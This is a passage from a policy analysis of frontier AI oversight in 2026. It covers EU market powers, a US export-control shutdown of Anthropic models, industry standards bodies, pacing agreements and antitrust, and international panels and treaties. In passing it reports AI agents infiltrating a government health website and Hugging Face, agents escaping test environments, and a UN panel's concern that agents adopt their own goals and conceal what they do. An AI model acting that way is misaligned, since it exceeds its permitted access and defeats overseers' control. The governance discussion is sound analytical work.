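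Even under the broader reading, the Commission can act only after the escape. Its powers to restrict, withdraw and recall a model all concern availability on the market, so they offer no clear way to halt a training run like the one OpenAI paused in 2026. A regulator charged with slowing development as well as sales would need a different power.

### The United States: voluntary review and a forced shutdown

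The US government began with a voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that participation is not compulsory because an executive order cannot create licences or penalties without a law behind it. The White House decided to keep the framework secret, and De Mooy complains that outsiders can't tell when the thirty days begin, what would justify an extension or what happens when time runs out. She wants developers to be free to release the model when the period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.

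Ten days after the order, the same administration forced two of the country's most capable models offline. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary. Within about a day, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 did not return until 30 June.

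The government relied on export-control law, which can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States. The law is unsettled on whether this applies to a person who sends questions to a model on an American server, because the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute gave the government such authority.

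Nobody outside the government can judge whether the danger justified the shutdown. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, adds that the administration did not explain why it lifted the restrictions or what had made the model safe in the meantime. He also points out that the government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently, though he considers it similarly capable. Some observers suspected retaliation because the Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic in March over limits on the use of its models. Without relying on that suspicion, Rasser objects that the government had no standing procedure for testing Amazon's claim or choosing a milder remedy. His objection would hold even if the claim was correct.

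The episode shows that a government can stop a frontier model within a day, far faster than the EU's sequence of alert, consultation and evaluation would allow. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute. A developer deciding whether to submit its next model for review has to take that threat into account, even though review is voluntary under the executive order.

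### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration returned to voluntary promises on September 29, when Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board.

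The Accord sets no penalties and gives no agency the job of supervising compliance. The National Law Review notes that it also leaves open who counts as independent, what the auditor must test and whether anyone will publish the results. A former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States compared it with the security agreements their team used to negotiate with companies, which by law had to be verifiable and enforceable. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the official observes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They say they "will" only meet regularly to establish standards. A company could therefore ignore its auditor without breaking a binding promise.

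The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is a small group of senior officials, including Michael, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson. Its task is to coordinate federal policy, consult companies and the public, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. The announced task includes no power to demand a document, stop a model or impose a fine. Some members do have such powers in their other posts. For example, Ferguson's commission can investigate companies under its own laws.

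Congress is considering a stronger power in the FRONTIER Act. As Sexton describes the bill, private auditors that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. This would cover the training runs that the EU's market powers seem to miss. But the bill would not require anyone to decide before each release whether the model should go ahead.

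### The American states

State laws already bind frontier developers, mainly by requiring disclosure and reporting. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits. For a company with billions in revenue, the California and New York penalties are far smaller than 3% of worldwide turnover. The laws may have more effect through the public record they create, which prosecutors, customers and investors can use.

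California has also begun to regulate AI auditors. Two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, provide for a registry of auditors and standards for their work, and Governor Gavin Newsom has sped up their implementation. A promise to hire an independent auditor means little if anyone can claim to be one, and the laws address this gap, which the White House Accord leaves open.

In November a four-member expert panel that Newsom had convened proposed going much further. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports its main recommendations:

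- State officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could carry one out.
- The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise.
- The state would consider assigning auditors to companies, instead of letting companies hire their own.
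- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours.
- The government could limit the use of AI to design AI.

The shutdown power would apply only after a company had refused to act. This narrows the scope for abuse, but it might also delay the response to the fast-moving incidents the power is meant for. The proposals have no legal force yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

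A federal law could override the state laws. In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt their common elements and then pre-empt the states. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that if Congress did so before the federal evaluators had working tests, the state rules would disappear before their replacement could function.

### Australia's planned regulator

Australia decided to legislate after an OpenAI agent infiltrated a government health website. On 10 November 2026 the government announced that a new regulator would oversee frontier AI companies operating there and work with the Australian AI Safety Institute. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. Those that broke these rules would face "significant penalties",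 according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

The announcement did not include a draft law, a starting date, the size of the penalties or a definition of the companies covered, and it did not mention a power to block a model. It is also unclear whether the regulator could punish a company based on the company's own reports. A parliamentary committee recommended wider "limited use" protections, which restrict how the authorities may use voluntary disclosures in enforcement, and the government has agreed to explore something similar. Without such protections, a developer has a reason to keep quiet about an escape that nobody else has noticed, but if they are too generous, it could avoid punishment by reporting first. Virkkunen's admission that she had learned of some incidents from the press suggests that developers may keep quiet even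 where reporting is compulsory.

### Should the law give someone the power to stop a model?

Supporters of such a law say the American government already stops models, but does it badly. Rasser proposes a statutory agency that would normally review a frontier model for 30 days before release. It could respond to an acute threat with a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. The government would bear the burden of proof, and the order would lapse unless the agency produced an independently validated finding and a written decision within 30 days. A narrow flaw might require only a patch and monitoring. Sexton argues that the United States vets other products, such as cars, medicines and nuclear technology, before they reach the public, and would not let their makers opt out of inspection.

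Developers disagree about whether a federal evaluator should be able to block a release. According to Khan, Anthropic proposes letting the government block or reverse a deployment, while OpenAI proposes a compulsory federal evaluation without the power to prevent release. OpenAI's plan would also let a developer go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline, so the strength of the check would depend on whether the evaluator had the staff and equipment to finish on time. Sexton puts the budget of the likely evaluator, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at $15 million and thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. Without a deadline, however, reviews could take years, as drug approvals sometimes do, while new models appear every few months.

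The Cato Institute, which is more worried about the government than about the models, objects that the executive can already remove a model from the market without published criteria, reasons or a route of appeal. It warns that a president could use this power to punish a company for the opinions its model expresses. Rasser agrees with much of this but concludes that a statute is needed, because the June shutdown lacked written findings, time limits and judicial review. This is a convincing response to the June shutdown but less complete as protection for the future. Much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities will be classified, which makes it hard to contest in court. Unless Congress also restricts the use of export controls against models, a president who disliked the agency's finding could bypass it by sending another export-control letter.

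Political control is a harder problem, because even a careful procedure needs someone to run it. Critics of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation say that its mission has shifted with the administration and that the Commerce Secretary can dismiss its head. Rasser accepts the criticism and replies that Congress should give the new agency's leaders fixed terms and protect its funding. But fixed terms help only if the president cannot dismiss the leaders early, and the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to prevent that. Private auditors would be more independent of the White House, but under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary would still decide whether to act on their warnings. Political control is also a concern in Europe, where commissioners are politicians too, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes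 relations between Brussels and the large American developers as already tense. Requiring several members with staggered terms to agree before stopping a model would make it harder for one politician to dictate the result, but it would also slow emergency decisions.

The remaining fear is that the companies would come to control their regulator. Khan notes that a body that keeps revising its standards is constantly open to influence from whoever knows the technology best, which in AI is usually the developer. Rif Saurous of the evaluation organisation METR told California's senate that auditors are also "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they can keep working with them. Rasser responds that going without an agency does not protect against company influence, because in June one company's unvalidated claim was enough to take another company's product off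 the market.

That is a fair argument against leaving things as they are, but a captured agency can still do harm. Its clearance could be worse than none, since customers and courts might trust it. California's proposal to have the state assign auditors addresses the cause more directly, because auditors would no longer need to please a laboratory to win their next contract. They would still need the laboratory's cooperation to understand the model, and might need its former employees to do the testing.

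## The industry's planned standards authority and the proposals to pace development

While legislators argued over who should be able to stop a model, three of the largest developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, began designing their own oversight body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They want it to write safety standards and certify auditors. Dario Amodei has gone further and asked for pacing, a deliberate slowdown in the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. American competition law allows most of the plan for a standards authority, but a slowdown agreed among rivals could be illegal.

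### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis argued that AI was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it and that the United States should set up a body to test the most capable models. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and have to compete for technical talent. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), independent members would hold the majority, and industry and government would also have seats. Hassabis doesn't say who would appoint the members or how they would vote.

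The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold on them would count as frontier-class. The developer would share that model up to 30 days before release. Working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories, the body's staff would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. The staff would at first develop these tests with the developers. Later they would write their own and keep them secret, because a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without making it safer.

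The benchmarks determine which developers come under the rules, so a developer near the threshold might prefer a low score. Hassabis expects the opposite, telling Axios that the frontier label would be a "prestige kind of asset". That is plausible for a start-up looking for customers, but less so for a company that would lose a month to testing and has a rival close behind.

The tests would become compulsory once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", but Hassabis doesn't say who would judge that. Making them compulsory would also require a law, or an agency with suitable powers, because a private body can't bar a developer from the American market. Until then, a developer could release a model that had failed the tests.

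More drastically, the proposal would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger were serious enough. Hassabis doesn't explain who would make that decision or how the laboratories would divide the burden. Unlike a body that only tests models, which can treat each one separately, a body that slows the whole industry has to decide how much each company gives up.

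The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's proposal within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. TechCentral found the proposal's clearest gap in China. Hassabis wants the rules to cover every frontier model wherever it comes from, but has not said how developers such as DeepSeek would be made to submit to an American body. Exclusion from the American market would hurt a company that sells there but do little to one that publishes its model weights, because Americans could still download them.

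### Amodei's alternative: a public agency

In June, Amodei had called for a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before airlines may fly them. The agency would have statutory power to block unsafe models. A public official would make the final decision, and a developer who ignored it would be breaking the law.

If Hassabis's tests became compulsory, his plan and Amodei's would both keep a model that failed testing off the American market. They would still differ in who paid the testers and how soon the work could begin. Hassabis wanted his standards body running before the end of 2026, which was realistic only if it was voluntary. A compulsory body, like Amodei's agency, would have to wait for Congress.

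A public agency would not automatically be independent of the companies. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft better than the FAA's inspectors did. Two of the aircraft then crashed, killing 346 people. An AI agency short of experts would be tempted to delegate in the same way.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

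Hassabis had wanted federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 2026). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

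The plans come from unnamed people familiar with them, so they may change. As 李 relays them, the authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how laboratories should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certify auditors and auditing firms.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. The group also had not settled how to divide the work between the authority and the center.

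*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that the plans in late September did not include enforcement powers. Without them, the authority would be an advisory body whose only useful power would be to refuse or withdraw an auditor's certificate, and that would matter only if companies had to use certified auditors. FINRA can punish the firms it oversees, and it answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. The authority's founders have adopted FINRA's industry funding but, for now, have left out a public supervisor.

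In early December the authority was still a plan. A news aggregator had reported a formal launch in early October, but no announcement from any of the three companies supported the report. On 3 December the companies that had signed the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Because of the delay, they will probably choose their first auditors before the authority has certified any.

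The names under discussion show how small the pool of experts is. The working group considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, for senior posts. Its candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and advises the Commerce Department's testing centre. Some of the people considered had not heard from the group. Barnes and Christiano are both well qualified, but METR might want the authority's certificate and Christiano helps to govern a company that would have to meet its standards, so the authority would need strict rules on when an adviser must stand aside.

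The founders don't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most open-source developers, though a developer could be included later if one of its models crossed the threshold. The authority would set that threshold, so three companies could help decide when a competitor's product needs examining, unless independent members controlled that decision.

### The call to slow down

The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July have some power over their companies, as OpenAI's staff showed after Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023. But signing it doesn't commit them to resign, and it doesn't restrain employees at rival companies who didn't sign.

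Amodei took up the theme in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He also worried about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which shortens the time between one generation of models and the next. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarises his plan in three steps, each giving power to different people.

| Step | Who gains power | What they could do | Main limit |
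|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors | Inspect a developer's systems and practices | They cannot stop a model |
| Industry coordination | Frontier developers, jointly | Set common safety standards and, if the law allows, a common pace | They cannot bind a developer who stays out |
| Global cooperation | Governments | Agree on rules that cover rival countries' developers | Each government must consent |

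An assessor who receives a finished model a few weeks before release can test what it does. An embedded evaluator could also see how the developer trained it, which warnings staff raised and whether anyone acted on them. Anthropic has committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for its rivals (ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026)).

The evaluators' influence would depend heavily on what they were allowed to publish. Regulators and customers could respond to a danger if the evaluators could report it without the company's permission. If they had to report only to management, they would give the company better information but no new reason to act on it.

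Pacing would begin with coordination, because common safety standards slow a developer only as much as it takes to meet them. A common pace would require the developers to agree on a measurable quantity, such as computing power used in training or months between releases, and to accept a stricter limit on it than they would otherwise choose. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call, but their endorsements don't set any such limit.

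Global cooperation has had the weakest start. In November, Canada joined five other countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. A treaty capping computing power would be far more demanding than this declaration.

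### Why developers can't simply agree on limits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as plain deals to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal without asking whether they did harm in the particular case. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a plaintiff could describe a pacing agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation.

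Such an agreement might be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public, because Congress had already decided that question. Much of the case for pacing rests on a similar claim, that competition between laboratories makes them careless.

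The government has objected to slow innovation before. In 1969 it accused American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. The comparison with AI laboratories is imperfect, because the car makers allegedly held back a device that would have made their product safer, whereas the laboratories would hold back the hazardous product itself. But companies can't be sure in advance that a judge would accept that distinction.

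Private plaintiffs can also sue and recover three times their losses. Four consumers have already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of agreeing to slow AI (Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their complaint draws on public statements, including Amodei's that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. To win, they must prove that the companies agreed to slow down. Companies that each slow down for their own reasons have not made an agreement, even if they do it in the same month. The suit may still discourage executives from discussing pace at all.

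### What the existing protections cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces antitrust risk for companies that do research together. It directs courts to judge joint ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government in time can be liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. Holland & Knight calls this protection partial. It would suit a shared project on detecting deception in models, for example, but the statute generally excludes agreements that restrict what the partners research outside the venture, as a pacing agreement would.

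The same statute protects organisations that write voluntary standards if their procedures are open and balanced, include a right of appeal and require decisions by consensus. Consensus here means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity. The Standards Authority might qualify, although its procedures would be harder to call balanced if Meta and the open-source developers had no part in them. Even if it qualified, the protection would cover the authority and not the companies that took part.

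Developers have more freedom to exchange technical warnings. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A laboratory could probably tell its rivals how an agent escaped a test environment. But the statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development, their models' capabilities or the timing of releases, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out.

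Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they carry it out. Stanley Woodward, who leads its antitrust division, has promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. The department's response to a review request would show whether it intended to sue, but consumers or competitors could still sue.

Several lawyers think AI companies exaggerate the antitrust problem. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room to work together on safety than the talk of a waiver suggests. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, says genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Both are persuasive about shared tests and incident reports, but less so about agreements to train smaller models or release them later.

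### What the government could change

Congress could exempt pacing agreements by statute. Fladgate describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver, but Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters because companies legally allowed to discuss their development schedules could easily go on to discuss prices and customers. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suspects the companies of using regulation and an exemption together to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

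A safer exemption would cover only a stated limit for a stated period, with a public official approving the terms and attending the meetings. Alternatively, the government could set a legal ceiling on training, so that developers would need no agreement with their rivals. Developers could lobby for such a law together, because American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government from antitrust suits.

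Public supervision would also help protect the Standards Authority against antitrust suits. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their wire connections to a securities dealer without giving him reasons or a hearing. The Supreme Court let him sue under the antitrust laws, noting that the SEC had no power to review that kind of decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court rejected a challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC supervised them. By going ahead without federal oversight, the three companies may have given up what was most likely to protect the Authority in court. If the Authority's members punished a developer by refusing to deal with it, that developer could bring a case much like Silver's.

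### Pacing by contract

Developers could also begin without Congress by signing the contract that Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed in October 2026. Under the contract, an independent supervisor's orders to stop would become binding only once enough laboratories had signed.

The founders would have to decide how many developers must sign before the contract takes effect. If they required every frontier developer, a single refusal would block it, and Zuckerberg has already rejected industry-wide coordination. If they required only three, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could begin at once, but they would be holding back their own development while Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese laboratories continued.

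The same condition creates a legal difficulty, because a laboratory that promises to accept limits only if its competitors do has come close to agreeing on limits with them, even if each signs a separate contract with the supervisor. The contract would be easier to defend if the supervisor judged each model on its own dangers, without dividing a total limit among the laboratories or telling one about another's plans. The arrangement would then work more as a safety check than as a way to pace development.

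A laboratory could still leave the contract, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want a statute eventually. But a contract could produce a public case in which an outsider tells a frontier developer to stop and the developer obeys, which no AI board has yet shown. Legislators would learn from it how much evidence a supervisor needs and how long a stop has to last.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed another approach, which combines thresholds with a reallocation of research effort. Under such a rule, a developer whose model crossed a danger threshold might have to move staff and computing power from capabilities to safety. The developer would lose less than in a full stop because its researchers and chips would stay in use, and the safety work that justified the delay would get done. The weakness is that compliance would be hard to measure. Research on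 making a model follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and more useful, so a company could relabel already planned work as safety research. An inspector would need enough access to see what the researchers were doing.

### Expertise and speed against capture and entrenchment

The best argument for an industry body is that the companies have the people and the computing power that testing requires. An industry levy could pay salaries that a government office can't match, and staff could revise a test as soon as a new model made it obsolete. However, Hassabis wanted a working body within months, and by early December the three companies had still not announced one, partly because the White House plan collapsed.

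Musk has suggested that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill to do this and, unlike a friendly auditor, a strong incentive to find faults. They also have an incentive to exaggerate those faults, and each would learn a good deal about the other's product. An independent body that borrowed testers from several laboratories might get most of the benefit with less risk of sabotage.

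Zuckerberg thinks companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace and should each answer for their own products. That would leave no common regulator to capture. But several laboratories, including Meta, disclosed in September that their agents had escaped test environments. If the existing incentives were strong enough, fewer agents would have escaped.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier partly addresses his objection, since a small company would face no testing costs. But the company would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor, and would then have to meet standards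 that its largest rivals had helped write.

Independent control over the threshold, published reasons for each decision and an appeal to someone outside the industry would each reduce that danger. Each would also slow the authority somewhat. The appeal would probably also require a public supervisor, because an appeal panel created and funded by the same companies would not reassure Gomez.

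## International bodies for AI: an advisory panel now, proposals for binding limits

A laboratory that dislikes one country's rules can move its work to another country, so national regulators can't fully control frontier AI alone. The United Nations has a standing body on AI, but it can only advise. Researchers have drafted plans for stronger bodies, which could cut a country off from trade or cap the computing power that developers use in training. No government has adopted any of these plans.

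### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The current co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

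The Panel's job is to summarise existing research on civilian AI in an annual report and, when it thinks them necessary, in shorter briefs. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution gives the Panel no right to test a model or demand documents, and nobody has to respond to its findings.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote but voted on the Panel's members in February 2026, according to Minkara on the website of the UN's information centre in Washington. The United States objected. Its representative said the country would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies open to authoritarian influence and complained that the selection was not transparent, the Inquirer reported. If the appointments had required consensus, that objection could have left the Panel without members.

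The resolution sets no voting rule for the Panel's findings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the task as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements, so a divided Panel can publish both views. The findings need no UN approval, so governments can't edit them. But governments can influence the Panel's future through the Assembly, which can reconsider the Panel's terms in the session that opens in September 2027.

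On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The Panel's press summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), names three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. The Panel found all three in the incident. It called neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will keep control.

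Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief attributes the company's failure to the model. They argue that the agents behaved as expected for a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, and that corporate liability already provides a legal remedy. Their complaint is partly about emphasis, since the Panel did discuss both poor security and liability. Because its mandate is non-prescriptive, the Panel can explain how liability might apply to AI but can't recommend that a court or regulator hold OpenAI liable.

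The Panel's independence is also in dispute. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges close ties between the Panel and donors who financed the companies it assessed. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest at nomination and afterwards, but has no rule on when a member must stand aside.

### Two-thirds votes and recorded dissent

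Before the Assembly settled on this design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), working with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued for giving governments a larger role. Their *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* called for a committee of 15 to 20 experts to write the annual report and a council of 40 member states to approve it. The experts would aim for consensus and include every credible position. A government that disagreed with a passage could add a dissenting footnote, but the council could change the text only by a two-thirds vote.

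On a council of 40, two thirds is 27 votes. A single government could therefore record its disagreement but could not delete a sentence, which it might be able to do under the consensus rule of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Morse and colleagues accept this difference because requiring every government to agree would take too long for an annual report on a fast-moving subject. But they would also require a two-thirds vote to approve the final report, so 14 governments together could still block it.

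The Assembly created no such council, so governments can't soften the Panel's findings. But they haven't endorsed them either, and Morse and colleagues expected endorsement to give a report more influence on policy. Recorded dissent would be less useful to a board that can stop a model's release, because a report can include two opinions but the board must either allow the release or block it.

### The September call for an international institution

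The leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement on the day of the Panel's brief. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21. In the statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders say they want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

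The power to convene states is much weaker than stop authority, because the states would still have to decide what to do. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding and defines no thresholds. The statement also does not show that its signatories would accept majority decisions. South Africa and Türkiye both signed it, though they had used the consensus rule to block the WTO's agreement on electronic commerce.

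### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that could penalize countries for refusing to regulate AI.

1. States agree on minimum standards for frontier AI, and the organisation adopts them.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator deals with the developers.
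3. The organisation examines the state's regulation and decides whether to certify the country.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

National regulators would do most of the inspecting, so governments would not have to open their leading laboratories to foreign officials, who might pass secrets to their own countries. A country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms directly.

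The plan would also make enforcement the default. Normally each country has to decide whether to punish an offender, and each would prefer that others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that every member's law would already contain them. Members would then have to act together to block the bans, much as under reverse consensus.

The threat would work best against countries that need the members' markets more than the members need theirs. If the United States stayed out, members would have to refuse American goods made with American AI, which could include almost anything designed or written with a chatbot's help. Few governments could bear the economic loss. Losing certification would also punish a country's careful developers along with the careless one, and a board might hesitate to use such a blunt penalty, as the Swiss supervisor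 hesitated over Credit Suisse. Trager and colleagues allow for a small group of states to start and others to join later. They also want the organisation's board to include frontier and non-frontier states, technical experts and civil society.

### Treaties that limit training

Certification can enforce almost any standard. Two treaty proposals published in 2025 are more specific, with controls triggered by the amount of computing power (compute) used in training.

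Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations, well below what current frontier models need. Members would track AI chips and check how owners use them. They would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

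In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a "conditional" treaty that would let developers exceed a compute threshold under supervision. Auditors would examine models above the threshold, along with the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

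| | Jurisdictional certification | Superintelligence agreement | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The organisation, through minimum standards | The states that join, in the treaty | The states that join, in the treaty |
| Agreement needed at the start | Broad agreement among states | Consent of each state that joins | Consent of each state that joins |
| How it is divided | It isn't: all countries meet the same standards | It isn't: one cap applies to every training run | It isn't: one threshold applies to every developer |
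| How breaches come to light | Reviews of national regulation | Chip tracking and checks on chip use | Audits and verification |
| What follows | Loss of trade and possibly of chips | Escalating measures against states that break or threaten the agreement | A pause in development |

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so all of them must agree to its first limit. Later decisions can follow another rule. How well the conditional treaty worked would depend heavily on the voting rule the safety institutes used to order a pause. If the vote had to be unanimous, a government could shield its own laboratory, but if any one institute could order a pause, a government could hold up a foreign rival.

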